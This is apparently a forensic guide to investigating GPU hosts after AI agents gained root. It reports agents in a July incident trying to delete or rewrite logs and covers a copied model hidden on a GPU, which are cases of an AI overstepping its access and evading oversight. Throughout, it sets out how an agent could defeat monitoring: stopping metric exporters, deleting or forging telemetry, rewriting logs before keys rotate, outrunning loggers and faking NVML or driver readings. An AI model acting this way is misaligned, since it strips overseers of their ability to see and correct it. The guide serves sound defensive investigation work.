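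According to the same guide, many organisations need to keep original logs only when the logs may serve as evidence. The logs in this investigation may, so the investigator should keep the host's own logs as well as the central copies. A difference between the two can reveal tampering.

For each copy, the investigator computes a hash, a short value that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the data. Matching hashes show that the copy is identical to the original as it was when hashed, but not that the original was accurate. Brezinski and Killalea also recommend recording who held the evidence and when, and tightly restricting access to it. If AI agents help with the analysis, they should work on a separate copy.

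Two details from July show why early copies matter. Copying OpenAI's security monitoring data when the alert arrived on 19 July would have captured it before the agents read the sensor credentials. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in, which helped the two companies see that they were probably investigating the same incident.

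### Capturing the suspect machine

If the suspect host is a virtual machine, the best place to copy it from is the hypervisor, the software that runs it on the physical machine. The hypervisor can copy the disks and memory without running any program inside the virtual machine, so an agent with root only inside that machine cannot alter the copying. A storage system can likewise copy disks that the host uses over a network.

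GPU memory is harder to capture. Operators often attach a GPU directly to a virtual machine, and an ordinary snapshot then leaves out the GPU's memory. Some hypervisors can't take a memory snapshot of such a machine at all. If the GPU isn't in confidential-computing mode, an administrator of the physical machine could in principle copy its memory directly, but few investigators will have a tool ready for this.

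On a physical host without a hypervisor, the investigator has to run programs on the suspect machine. NIST's forensic guide recommends running trusted tools from write-protected media, because an attacker may have replaced the installed ones. It also warns that malicious software in the kernel can give false data to trusted tools. Even a clean copy of nvidia-smi is exposed to this problem, because it gets its figures from the host's driver. Investigators should save the output with the exact command and time, and treat it as unverified until they have checked it against other records.

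These queries are still worth running because they take seconds and the data may soon be gone. I would start with the GPU's process list, memory in use and energy counter, since a program can exit and release its memory at any time. For the rest, NIST suggests collecting network connections, login sessions, contents of main memory, running processes, open files, network configuration and the system time, in that order.

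The investigator should examine a read-only copy of the disks on a clean machine, so that the suspect operating system cannot affect which files are visible. Hashes can show whether the driver, NVML and exporter files match NVIDIA's published versions. A match does not rule out tampering with the driver, because the agent could have altered it only in memory.

Stopping the agent need not disturb any of this evidence. The agent's model usually runs on a different machine from the one it controls, so its operator can stop it from sending commands without touching the GPU host. Programs the agent has already started, including any copied model, will keep running. Disconnecting the host from the network is riskier because a hidden program may wipe evidence when it loses the connection, as Brezinski and Killalea warn. It is better to take the snapshot first, unless a copied model is causing harm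 that must be stopped immediately.

### What a reboot destroys

A reboot clears main memory, along with the lists of running programs, open files and network connections. It also removes the weights from GPU memory, the GPU's process list and the driver's buffer of recent samples, and it resets the energy counter.

The way a machine is shut down also affects what evidence survives. A normal shutdown deletes temporary files and can let malicious software remove its traces, according to NIST. Cutting the power preserves more of those files but can corrupt any that were open. Neither method saves the contents of memory. In some clouds, stopping a virtual machine also discards its local disks.

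The infoROM should survive, and the investigator can read it by moving the card to a clean machine with a trusted driver. This can't undo any change the agent made on the card itself.

Reinstalling the machine destroys the evidence on its disks as well. On 5 July, OpenAI preserved the storage of the compromised Artifactory server before bringing a rebuilt one online. After 19 July, it reinstalled the compromised worker nodes and began rebuilding the whole cluster. OpenAI does not say whether it copied the nodes' disks or memory first.

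### Aligning the clocks

The division into before, during and after depends on comparing times from different machines, whose clocks may disagree. Brezinski and Killalea advise recording the difference between each system's clock and UTC, and noting whether each timestamp uses UTC or local time. If the offset is the source's clock minus a reference clock, then:

corrected time = recorded time − offset

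Suppose the host's log records the escalation to root at 02:40:00. The monitoring server collects readings every 30 seconds, and its archive shows 28 GB of GPU memory coming into use shortly afterwards. The monitoring server's clock is accurate, but the host's clock is 90 seconds slow.

| Event | Clock | Recorded time | Offset | Corrected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reading with the memory empty | Monitoring server | 02:40:30 | 0 s | 02:40:30 |
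| First reading with 28 GB in use | Monitoring server | 02:41:00 | 0 s | 02:41:00 |
| Escalation to root | Host | 02:40:00 | −90 s | 02:41:30 |

The recorded times put the 28 GB reading a minute after the escalation, when an agent with root could have fabricated it, but the corrected times put it 30 seconds before. If the agent never gained access to the archive, the reading is sound, and whoever loaded the model did so without the root access gained at 02:41:30. That could have been the agent using an ordinary account, or someone else.

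The offset has its own margin of error. The investigator can put two events in order only if the gap between their corrected times is larger than the combined error. An error of 10 seconds in the host's offset would not affect the order here, but an error of 45 seconds would make it uncertain.

A clock offset measured during the investigation may also differ from the offset on the night of the incident. Clocks drift, and NIST's forensic guide notes that differences in time settings can be intentional. Investigators can get a better estimate from an event that two systems recorded close to the time of the escalation, such as a network connection logged by both the host and a network switch.

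Some hosts also publish their own clock readings to the monitoring server. Subtracting the server's timestamp from each reading gives a history of the offset, apart from small network delays. If the offset jumps by 90 seconds around the time of the escalation, someone may have changed the host's clock, although an automatic time correction would look similar.

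## Gaps left by stopped metric exporters

Once the clocks are aligned, the investigator can read the telemetry archive. Stopping the metric exporter is the crudest way for an agent with root on a GPU host to keep new readings out of the archive. The monitoring server itself records the resulting gap. But exporters also stop for ordinary reasons, so the investigator has to work out what kind of gap it is and how often such gaps ordinarily occur.

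### What the archive shows

NVIDIA's DCGM exporter takes new readings every 30 seconds by default, according to NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry*. Prometheus fetches them once a minute by default and gives up on a fetch after 10 seconds, according to Prometheus' *Configuration*. With these defaults, an exporter that is down for 20 seconds has about a one-in-three chance of missing a fetch. Hiding a model for an hour would require keeping the exporter off the whole time, which would remove about 60 samples of each metric.

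Operators often change these intervals. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) report that Perlmutter, a US supercomputer, samples its GPUs every 10 seconds. DCGM can sample every 100 to 200 milliseconds, but large clusters rarely sample that often, according to *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026). An archive can also have longer intervals between readings than the original collection. In *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026) studied a German computing centre that collected readings every minute, but the archive they analysed held one every ten minutes. An exporter there could be off for most of a ten-minute interval without leaving a visible gap in the archive.

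Prometheus' *Jobs and instances* lists the samples that Prometheus stores about each fetch. The `up` series is 1 if the fetch succeeded and 0 if it failed, and others give the fetch's duration and the number of samples the exporter returned. Robust Perception's *whats up doc* points out that the value of `up` does not come from the exporter. An agent with root on the exporter's host can make a fetch fail, but it can't remove the zero that the server then writes.

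These extra samples help to distinguish several events that would all look like missing GPU readings on a graph.

| What happened | `up` for that exporter | Number of samples returned |
|---|---|---|
| The exporter or its whole host stopped answering | 0 | 0 |
| The exporter answered without some or all GPU readings | 1 | Lower than usual |
| Prometheus no longer had the exporter on its list | No new values | No new values |
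| Prometheus itself was down | No new values for any machine | No new values for any machine |
| Someone later deleted only the GPU readings | 1 | Normal |

The third row can occur in Kubernetes when someone deletes the exporter's container and the server's list updates automatically. The `up` series would then end without ever reaching zero.

Prometheus marks a series as stale after a single fetch that fails or no longer returns it, and the series disappears from graphs after its last sample. Rampke (2018) asked in *Staleness and failed scrapes* whether this was a fault, and a developer replied that it was consistent with the design.

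If the server is down, it can't write the marker, and graphs carry the last value forward for up to five minutes by default. This explains why Teja (2022), in *Why don't I see gaps in instance vectors*, saw no gap after a shorter shutdown. The investigator should therefore work from the raw samples and their timestamps.

Counters help show what restarted. The exporter's own counters return to zero when it restarts. The GPU's energy counter should keep rising unless the driver reloads, so if it reset during the gap, the driver probably reloaded. The driver can't normally reload while a program is using the GPU, so any model in GPU memory before the reload had to stop.

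### Removing samples the server already holds

A compromised host can return false metrics the next time the monitoring server fetches them, but it can't use the fetch to remove metrics the server has already collected. Removing those requires access to the monitoring server, its disk or an account that controls them.

Prometheus has an interface for deleting series, but it is off unless someone starts the server with a particular option, so turning it on normally requires a restart. The investigator can query the server for its start time and current options. In OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, the software that manages the built-in Prometheus server reverses any attempt to turn the interface on, according to Red Hat's *Allow using adminAPI with built-in prometheus*. A cluster administrator could probably get around this, but only by making further changes that might leave traces.

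When someone deletes data through the interface, Prometheus records the deletion in separate "tombstone" files and leaves the samples on disk until it next merges its files or someone orders a clean-up. Even after a clean-up, the names of the deleted series may still appear in some queries. An investigator who exports only query results will miss deleted samples that are still on disk, so it is better to copy the server's whole data directory.

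An agent with access to the server's disk could delete the files directly, but deleting a block would leave a gap in the records of the whole cluster. According to Prometheus' *Storage*, each block covers two hours of readings from every monitored machine, and the server later merges blocks into longer ones of up to a tenth of the retention period. With the default retention of 15 days, a merged block can cover 36 hours. The newest samples are also stored in a write-ahead log, which holds at least two hours of raw data and may preserve samples that are missing elsewhere.

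The stored sample counts can also show that data was deleted. If Prometheus recorded that it kept 95 samples from a fetch at 03:00, and the archive now holds 40 for that exporter and minute, something removed the other 55 after the server received them. An agent could delete the counts too, but then `up` and the other metrics Prometheus records about each fetch would be missing for one machine while the server was clearly running.

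Someone could also use Prometheus's tool for importing old data to fill a gap with invented readings. The tool can't import stale markers. A GPU reading at a minute when `up` was 0 cannot have come from that minute's fetch, so the investigator should look for such readings.

Some operators send a second copy of their GPU readings to another system. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) describes how the Polaris supercomputer takes readings every five seconds and sends them to permanent storage outside the machine.

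### What else stopped, and what restarted

An investigator can narrow down the cause of a gap by checking which other readings stopped. The 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) runs four exporters on each machine that together cover the GPUs and the rest of the system. If processor and network readings continue while the GPU readings stop, the machine was on and connected, and the cause lies with the GPU exporter, the driver or the card. If all readings stop, the more likely causes are a reboot, a power cut or a lost network connection.

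A gap that starts at the same minute on many machines is usually caused by the network, the monitoring server or planned maintenance. That is much less safe to assume after an agent has gained cluster administrator rights, because Kubernetes often manages all the GPU exporters through one object, so a single change to it can stop them all.

Records from Kubernetes, the cluster's control system, may explain the gap. They show container restarts and usually the reason, such as running out of memory. Kubernetes keeps event records for only an hour by default, so they are among the first things to copy. Its restart information comes from software on the host, which root can alter. Requests to delete or change the exporter through Kubernetes are better evidence, because Kubernetes can log them on another machine, along with the account that made them.

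Research clusters more often use Slurm, a scheduler that assigns machines to jobs. At the German centre, Slurm tests the GPUs every 30 minutes and takes faulty machines out of service. A Slurm entry that matches a gap in the readings makes an innocent explanation more likely, but its time may not be close to when the gap began. On 12 June 2025, for example, the GPU readings disappeared at 07:30 and the health check caught the fault many hours later.

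Periods without GPU readings are normal on some clusters. Perlmutter's GPU sampling covers running jobs, as does the public dataset from TX-Gaia, a 448-GPU cluster. If a monitoring system collects readings only for scheduled jobs, a copied model running outside the scheduler would produce no telemetry and leave no gap in the expected readings.

### Energy used during the gap

The energy counter keeps running while the exporter is off. If *E* is the counter's value and *t* is the time of the reading, the average power across the gap is:

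average power = (E after − E before) / (t after − t before)

Suppose the last reading before a gap is from 02:45 and the first one after it is from 03:25, which is 2,400 seconds later. The counter is in millijoules, and it has gone from 812,000,000 to 1,298,000,000. That is a rise of 486,000 joules:

486,000 J / 2,400 s = 202.5 W

If this card draws 70 watts when idle, idling through the gap would have used only 168,000 joules. The other 318,000 joules would be enough to raise its draw to 600 watts for ten minutes, or to do lighter work throughout the gap. The average doesn't show which of these happened or what the work was, so the investigator needs to check whether the scheduler had assigned a legitimate job to the card.

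The idle power figure should come from the same card on a night when it was idle. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) assumes 40 watts for each unallocated GPU in TX-Gaia because the telemetry doesn't cover them. That assumption may be good enough for forecasting a cluster's electricity use, but it could hide a loaded model that receives no requests, which might raise one card's average power only slightly.

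Timing error matters most for short gaps. With a 30-second exporter interval, each reading may be up to 30 seconds old when Prometheus fetches it. The actual time between the readings before and after the gap could be up to 30 seconds longer or shorter than the difference between their timestamps. That is about 1% of a 40-minute gap but 25% of a two-minute gap.

If the driver reloaded during the gap, subtraction no longer works. The new value covers only the energy used since the reload, so it is a lower bound on the energy used during the whole gap.

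The counter is also in-band, so an agent with root could make it resume at a value consistent with an idle card. A high average is therefore more informative than a low one, because an agent trying to hide a model has little reason to report extra energy.

### Ordinary causes and how often they occur

A gap may appear because the exporter crashed or because a driver reset left it with nothing to read. Maintenance and network failures can also cause gaps, but they usually affect more than the GPU readings. A profiling tool, used to study a program's performance, can take over hardware counters that some DCGM metrics need. Those metrics then disappear, but readings of memory use and power should continue, so a profiling conflict is a poor explanation for a gap in every metric.

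The most misleading cause of a gap is probably a GPU that has "fallen off the bus", meaning the host can no longer communicate with it. Bidollahkhani and colleagues list 69 GPU incidents between January 2025 and early February 2026, including 24 of this kind. In the five they examined in detail, temperature, power and utilisation often looked normal before some or all of the GPU readings vanished, while the machine could go on reporting. An agent that stopped the GPU exporter could leave much the same pattern.

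The five cases are weaker evidence for the timing than they seem, because the researchers used the drop in samples to set the time of each failure. The driver normally reports a lost card as Xid error 79, so the investigator should look for that message in the host's system log. According to *From Detection to Recovery*, DCGM records Xid errors only after the GPU has halted, so the exporter may never publish the error.

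Published figures give only a rough idea of how often telemetry is missing. In the TX-Gaia data, the ratio of GPUs with telemetry to GPUs allocated to jobs had a median of 100% and was at least 86% in 90% of minutes. In the other 10% of minutes, more than 14% of allocated GPUs could lack readings, though some of this gap may come from matching two sets of records with different clocks. *OmniPilot* (2026) found per-job statistics for roughly 92% of jobs on another cluster, but a missing job summary is different from a stopped exporter.

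An investigator needs to know how often one machine loses its GPU readings while its other readings continue, and neither figure measures this. The German study collected the right kind of data but had not yet published its gap statistics. It is better to measure the rate in the cluster's own archive, using readings from before the agent had access. A cluster of 100 machines with 15 days of readings provides 36,000 one-hour windows. If 180 of them contain a GPU-only gap, the ordinary rate is 0.5%.

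### How much a gap should raise suspicion

Bayes' rule combines this rate with how suspicious the investigator was beforehand. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent that tampered with telemetry would leave a gap in 50% of windows, compared with 0.5% of ordinary windows. The likelihood ratio is 50% / 0.5% = 100, so a gap multiplies the odds of tampering by 100. If the investigator initially put the probability of tampering at 1%, the odds were 1 to 99:

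(1 / 99) × 100 = 100 / 99, or a probability of about 50%

The result depends heavily on the ordinary rate of gaps. If 5% of windows have gaps, the likelihood ratio is only 10 and the probability rises to about 9%. The 50% figure is even harder to estimate without any published case of such tampering.

The investigator also has to choose the window before looking for gaps, for example the first hour after the agent gained root. If 0.5% of ordinary windows contain a gap, someone who searches 200 of them should expect to find one by chance. A crash that lasts three hours counts once. Multiplying the odds by 100 for each hour would treat it as three independent events.

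Under the same assumptions, a window without a gap lowers the probability only from 1% to about 0.5%. An agent could have left the exporter running and made it report false values.

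## Deleted and rewritten logs

GPU readings show that something used a card. Logs on the host can show which program started, under whose account, and which files it opened. An agent with root can delete or rewrite those logs, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do in July. Human intruders often do the same. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) cites a finding that analysts found signs of log tampering in 72% of attack investigations.

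### Which logs would show a model being loaded

Usually only the program that loads a model records the model's name. The other logs record events around the load, and the investigator has to infer from them which model was loaded.

| Log | What loading a model could leave | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel and driver messages | The driver starting or reloading; Xid errors | A load without faults, which normally produces no message |
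| Container runtime (the software that starts containers) | The container's image and start time, and often the program's own output, which may name the model | Programs outside containers |
| Scheduler | The job, its account, its GPUs, and its start and end times | Work that someone started without the scheduler |
| Linux audit log | The program starting, then opening the weights file and the GPU's device files | Anything the operator's audit rules leave out |
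| Shell history | Commands that somebody typed at a prompt | Commands that software ran directly |

The audit log is the most useful of these if its rules cover the right files, but many operators record only logins and program starts. Shell history is the least useful. An agent's software often runs commands in a way that saves no history, so an empty history file does not suggest deletion.

The agent's own software may also keep a log. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write this log to a simple text file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

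### Signs that someone removed or changed entries

The simplest check is to compare the host's logs with copies forwarded to another machine. If the forwarded copy has an entry from 02:12 and the host's file does not, something removed it from the host. Hosts also delete old logs on a schedule, so this only works for a period that both copies should cover. Once the agent has root, it can stop the forwarding or send false entries, and both copies may then contain the same false record.

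Sequence numbers can reveal a deletion even without a second copy of the log. Linux's audit system gives each event a serial number, so if event 48,274 directly follows event 48,210, 63 events are missing. Overload can also cause gaps. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing loggers lost between 31% and 98% of their data in tests under heavy load. A gap is therefore weak evidence of deletion during a busy hour, but much more suspicious on a quiet host around the time of the escalation. An agent with enough time could renumber the remaining entries, but not those in a forwarded copy it cannot reach.

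The common Linux filesystem ext4 records changes to a file's size, location and timestamps in a journal, a small area of the disk, before making them. If a log file's timestamp puts its last change at 02:38 but the journal holds a change to that file from 02:52, someone has probably set the timestamp back. The journal reuses its space, so on a busy disk this trace may soon disappear. Root could also falsify the journal by changing the host's clock, which supplies its times, or by writing to the disk without going through the filesystem.

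Deleting a file usually leaves its contents on the disk until the system reuses the space. An investigator can search this unallocated space for old log entries, including those from earlier versions of a rewritten file. Solid-state drives often clear the space soon after a deletion, and an agent can overwrite it. Linux also keeps a deleted file's contents for as long as a program has the file open. A log that the agent deleted may therefore be fully recoverable while the logging service still has it open, which is another reason not to reboot the host.

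Snapshots are harder for the agent to alter when a separate storage system makes and keeps them. Root access on the host is not normally enough to delete them, although cloud administrator rights may be. Investigators could compare the current log with an hourly snapshot from 02:00 to see whether entries from 01:45 have changed since, but the snapshot contains nothing from after 02:00.

The last check is to look for events that other records imply but the log lacks. If the driver reported an Xid error for a program at 02:20 and the audit log has no record of that program starting, the log may be incomplete. Before drawing that conclusion, the investigator should confirm that the log recorded other program starts that night. An agent with root could remove every trace of the program from the host, but it would also have to alter or delete the scheduler's records and the stored GPU readings,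 which are often on other machines.

An agent with root and enough time could therefore defeat all of these checks on the host. They work when the agent makes a mistake, runs out of time or cannot reach the other copy.

### Forward-secure logs

A tamper-evident log can expose changes to older entries even if the agent makes no mistakes. The host uses a message authentication code (MAC) to compute a tag from each entry and a secret key, then attaches the tag to the entry. Anyone who changes an entry without having the key cannot produce the right tag.

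An agent with root could read the key from the host's memory, so the host replaces the key after each entry and erases the old one:

tag_i = MAC(K_i, entry_i)

K_(i+1) = H(K_i), then erase K_i

H is a one-way hash function, so anyone who has K_4 can easily compute K_5 but has no practical way to compute K_3. An agent that steals the current key can therefore tag future entries but not past ones.

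The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called this property forward integrity. Their scheme changed the key after each period of time. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, change it after every entry and also link the entries in a chain. Leaving out the encryption they add, the scheme is:

Y_i = H(Y_(i−1), entry_i)

tag_i = MAC(K_i, Y_i)

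Each tag then also covers all earlier entries. A trusted machine holds the first key, K_1, so it can compute all later keys and check every tag.

Suppose a log has five entries, and the agent gains control just after the host writes entry 4 but before it erases K_4.

| Entry | Time | True event | Can the agent forge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10:05 | The agent logs in to an ordinary account | No, K_1 no longer exists on the host |
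| 2 | 02:12:40 | A program opens a 28 GB weights file | No, K_2 no longer exists on the host |
| 3 | 02:12:41 | The program opens the GPU's device file | No, K_3 no longer exists on the host |
| 4 | 02:40:00 | A process gains root | Yes, the agent has K_4 |
| 5 | 02:41:30 | The agent starts a second program | Yes, K_5 = H(K_4) |

If the agent changes entry 2, it needs a new tag made with K_2. With a 256-bit tag, a random guess has a 1 in 2^256 chance of being right. Deleting entries 2 and 3 and moving entry 4 up also fails, because the trusted machine would check the second entry with K_2.

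The agent found K_4 on the host, so it can rewrite entry 4, the record of its own escalation, as a routine software update. It can also invent a harmless entry 5 and give both entries valid tags. If the host had erased K_4 a moment earlier, the agent would have found only K_5 and could not have made a valid tag for the rewritten entry 4.

The tags also do not show where the true entries end, because the false entries 4 and 5 pass the same check as entries 1 to 3. The investigator still has to date the compromise from other evidence. If the agent gained root before it loaded the model, every entry about the load comes from the period that the scheme cannot protect.

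### Removing the end of the log

The agent could also delete everything after entry 1. The tag on entry 1 would still be correct, so the shortened log would pass the check. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI agents for biosecurity risks, reports the same problem in its own log, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. To detect the deletion, someone has to keep the latest hash and the entry count somewhere else.

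The agent lacks K_2, so it can't continue the shortened log past 02:10. That is suspicious if any other record shows the host running at 03:00. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the trusted machine has a record of the log's existence from the start, and the log is supposed to end with a special closing entry. The agent can't forge that entry at an earlier point, but its absence may only mean that the host crashed. An operator can make a gap in the log more informative by having the host write an entry every minute and send it to another machine.

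Some newer loggers save space by keeping one running tag for the whole log. A failed check then doesn't show which entry changed, so a single altered line could put a whole night's log in doubt. Saving the tag from time to time helps to narrow down where the change is. But Zhao and colleagues note that an intruder could delete recent entries and replace the current tag with an old saved one, and the shortened log would pass the check. Their logger, Nitro, encrypts its saved tags to prevent this.

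A failed check isn't always a sign of tampering either. A crash can destroy a tag or key that existed only in memory, and Ahmad and colleagues say such false alarms are hard to distinguish from an attack. An investigator should check whether the host crashed or restarted around the time of the last valid entry.

Anyone who holds K_1, including the person who checks the log, can forge all of it. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography so that someone can check a log without being able to forge it, which would suit a case where the operator and the investigator do not trust each other.

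### Hash trees

Checking a hash chain requires going through the entries one by one. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree instead. The bottom level has a hash of each entry, and each higher hash combines the two below it. The hash at the top, called a commitment, changes if any entry changes.

In a log of eight entries, someone who has the commitment can check entry 3 using the entry itself and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach's proof was 3 KB, while a hash chain might need 800 MB.

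The tree can also show that an older and a newer commitment agree on all the entries they share. This would expose a logger that replaced the entries from some earlier point onward. An investigator who had kept only a commitment from 02:00, not a full copy of the log, could check that the entries up to that time are unchanged.

Someone outside the host must have kept that commitment. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log isn't tamper-evident if nobody audits it, because an untrusted logger can recompute the tree. GPU hosts could hold commitments for each other. Schneier and Kelsey describe a similar arrangement in which machines write one another's latest chain values into their own logs. An agent with root on one host then couldn't change that host's earlier log entries undetected, though it might if it had root across the cluster.

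Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, apply the idea to AI agents. Their prototype puts each batch of an agent's actions into a hash tree, links the batches together and publishes the resulting hash on a public blockchain. If M_t is the top hash of batch *t*, it publishes:

R_t = H(M_t, R_(t−1))

With 100 actions in a batch, this cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions. In tests on synthetic workloads, the prototype detected every edit, deletion and reordering, as expected, since hashes are designed to detect such changes. The paper explicitly does not try to solve the harder problem of actions that never reach the recorder. The recorder also leaves out the agent's reasoning, which was the better indicator of deception in July.

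### Sealed journals, cloud digests and write-once storage

An investigator is more likely to find forward-secure logging in systemd's journal, the main system log on many Linux machines. Its sealing option creates two keys. One stays on the host and changes every 15 minutes by default, and the operator should store the other elsewhere to check the log later. If the host's key last changed at 02:30 and the agent gained root at 02:40, the agent could alter the entries from those ten minutes without detection, and those entries might well show how it gained root. Sealing helps only if the operator turned it on before the host was compromised.

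A host can also seal and forward its logs at the same time. Ghaf's *System Logs*, the documentation of an open-source platform for secure devices, describes independent paths for sealing and forwarding. If forwarding fails for an hour, the sealed copy can still show whether that hour's entries have changed.

Amazon Web Services offers signed digests for CloudTrail, its log of activity in a cloud account. With this option on, Amazon produces a file every hour containing hashes of that hour's logs, a link to the previous digest and Amazon's signature. An agent with administrator rights over the account cannot forge the signature, because Amazon holds the key, but the agent may still be able to delete the logs and digests. The break in the series would reveal the deletion, but the digests cannot restore the deleted logs.

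Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can only detect deletion, and that preventing it takes storage nobody can rewrite. Linux can mark a file so that programs may only add to it, but root can remove the mark. Some cloud storage services have a stricter lock that stops even an account administrator from deleting a file before a set date. The investigator should check when the lock took effect and whether it covered the files in question.

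Write-once drives do the same job locally, but somebody has to replace them when they fill up. Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues built a cheaper version, Socarrat, from a single-board computer that costs about €100 and appears to the host as an ordinary USB drive. The investigator should read any such drive on a clean machine, as with the host's own disks.

An investigator cannot add any of these protections after the incident, and many agent deployments probably lack them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has named the integrity of audit trails as a gap and called for logs that agents cannot tamper with.

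### Entries lost before they are protected

Even in a well-protected log, each new entry exists only in the host's memory for a short time. An agent that gains root in that time can delete the entry before it reaches safe storage. This puts the most recent entries at risk, which would show how the agent gained root.

Loggers delay sending entries because sending them one at a time is slow. Ahmad and colleagues tested one fast connection on which a drive could take just over 50,000 small entries per second, while a modern machine can produce hundreds of thousands. Copying each entry to isolated memory immediately also hurts performance. *The HitchHiker's Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* (2024) measured a slowdown of up to 52.6%.

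Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, compared these delays with the time it takes to gain root. They tested working attacks on 15 recent Linux flaws. The three fastest gained root and shut down the logger in 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds. The logging delays were usually much longer:

| Logger | Time before an entry is protected | Cost or requirement |
|---|---|---|
| auditd (standard on Linux) and sysdig | 1–10 seconds under heavy load; less under light load, but still longer than the attacks | No special protection against tampering |
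| eAudit, a research logger | About 100 milliseconds under heavy load; about 10 seconds on average under light load | Runs on ordinary Linux |
| HardLog | No delay for critical events; up to 15 milliseconds for others | Separate device and a modified kernel; 6.3% average slowdown |
| WinSeal, Mishra and Sekar's improved eAudit | 0.7–5 milliseconds, with peaks below 10 | Constant connection to a secure server; 9.5% slowdown |

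The times for auditd, sysdig and eAudit cover only the period before an entry reaches the log file. If that file is on the host, root can still change it, so the entry remains exposed until a copy leaves the machine.

eAudit's result under light load is particularly relevant to a GPU host that is idle at night. Each processor core kept its own small store of entries and emptied it only when that core was next active, so entries on an idle core could wait a long time. Some delays approached 100 seconds. WinSeal lets active cores empty the stores of idle ones.

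HardLog treats starting a program or changing its permissions as a critical event. Before the host carries out such an event, HardLog sends all the entries so far to a separate device that the host cannot rewrite. This should catch most escalations, since attackers usually need one of these events to gain control. Other entries follow within 15 milliseconds. Ahmad and colleagues considered that short enough because the fastest known attack on logs took hundreds of milliseconds, but Mishra and Sekar's attacks took 15 milliseconds or less. HardLog is a research prototype whose code Microsoft made read-only in August 2025.

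WinSeal is faster than HardLog for ordinary entries, but its peak delay of just under 10 milliseconds is still longer than the fastest attack. A brief network fault lengthens the delay because entries pile up on the host. WinSeal can also tag each entry as the host creates it, which raises the total slowdown to 15%. The agent could still delete the waiting entries, but the tags would let the investigator detect the deletion. WinSeal derives each key from the entry's sequence number, so if a few entries are lost under heavy load, the investigator can still check the later ones.

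Nitro also tags entries immediately and lost almost no data in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but it does not stop an agent from deleting entries. An investigator might therefore be able to prove that the agent deleted the record of its escalation but still not know how the escalation happened.

GPU readings are exposed in the same way while the exporter holds them for collection. If the agent gained root at 02:40:00, it could have changed a reading taken at 02:39:45 that Prometheus did not collect until 02:40:10.

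## False readings from nvidia-smi and the driver

An archive with no gaps or deletions can still be wrong if the agent altered the software that produced the readings. Suppose nvidia-smi shows almost no memory in use on an 80 GB card that holds a 28 GB model. The false figure could have come from nvidia-smi, NVML, the kernel driver or the card's firmware. The investigator needs to identify the source because it determines which other readings are still reliable.

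### What a false reading implies at each layer

| Altered layer | Access needed | What stays true | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| nvidia-smi | Root wherever that copy is installed, including inside a container | The exporter's readings | A clean copy of nvidia-smi, run at the same moment |
| NVML | Root wherever that copy is installed | The driver's messages, and readings that programs get from the driver without NVML | A clean copy of the library, used with the same driver |
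| Kernel driver | Root on the host | Only records that bypass the driver | Signatures, boot records and a memory image |
| GPU firmware | Root on the host, plus a flaw in signed firmware or in the signature check | Measurements from outside the card | Attestation |

A fake nvidia-smi mainly misleads whoever runs it. The exporter reads its figures directly from NVML, so the archive would still show 28 GB in use. If the only evidence is nvidia-smi output in the agent's transcript, the investigator also has to consider that the tool call may have been falsified.

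A fake NVML library can mislead nvidia-smi and the exporter in the same way. But programs can also check free GPU memory through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU computing, which communicates with the driver separately from NVML. If CUDA reports 51 GB free and NVML reports 79 GB, at least one of the readings is wrong.

If the driver returns false data, CUDA may too. Investigators can read the infoROM by moving the card to a clean machine, but they could not detect a loaded model this way because moving the card clears its GPU memory.

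### Checking the host's software

The investigator can start by comparing the hashes of the driver files on the copied disks with the hashes of the files in NVIDIA's release of the same driver version. The suspect host's package manager can make a similar comparison, but it relies on a list of hashes that root can edit.

nvidia-smi and NVML should match exactly. The kernel driver may not, because NVIDIA publishes source code for it and many hosts compile their own copy. A locally compiled driver matches no published hash even if nobody tampered with it. The investigator can compile the same source with the same tools and compare the results.

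Signatures show who approved a driver file. When secure boot is on, the firmware starts only signed boot software, and most Linux distributions then refuse to load unsigned drivers. The operator normally supplies the signing key for a locally compiled driver. The investigator should find out where that key was stored, because an agent with root could have signed a driver with any key on the host.

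The host's own report that secure boot was on is another in-band reading. Measured boot provides better evidence. Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with registers that software can add to but cannot set to a chosen value. As the machine starts, each stage hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM, which computes:

new value = H(old value, hash of the next component)

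The TPM's registers hold the results of a hash chain like those in tamper-evident logs. The TPM signs the final values along with a random number from the investigator, which shows that the signature is new. The investigator then recalculates the chain from the boot log and checks that the values match. The TPM has to sign the values before anyone restarts the machine, because a restart resets the registers.

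The registers usually cover the machine's firmware, its secure-boot settings and the kernel, but not drivers that load later. Linux can also record a hash of those drivers if the operator has turned that feature on. Even then, the hash only covers the driver file as it was when the kernel loaded it, and the agent could have changed the running code afterwards.

To look for such changes, the investigator extracts the driver's code from a memory image and compares it with a clean build. Some differences are normal because the kernel adjusts addresses when it loads a driver and patches some code while running. A call from the driver into code that belongs to no known part of the system is much more suspicious.

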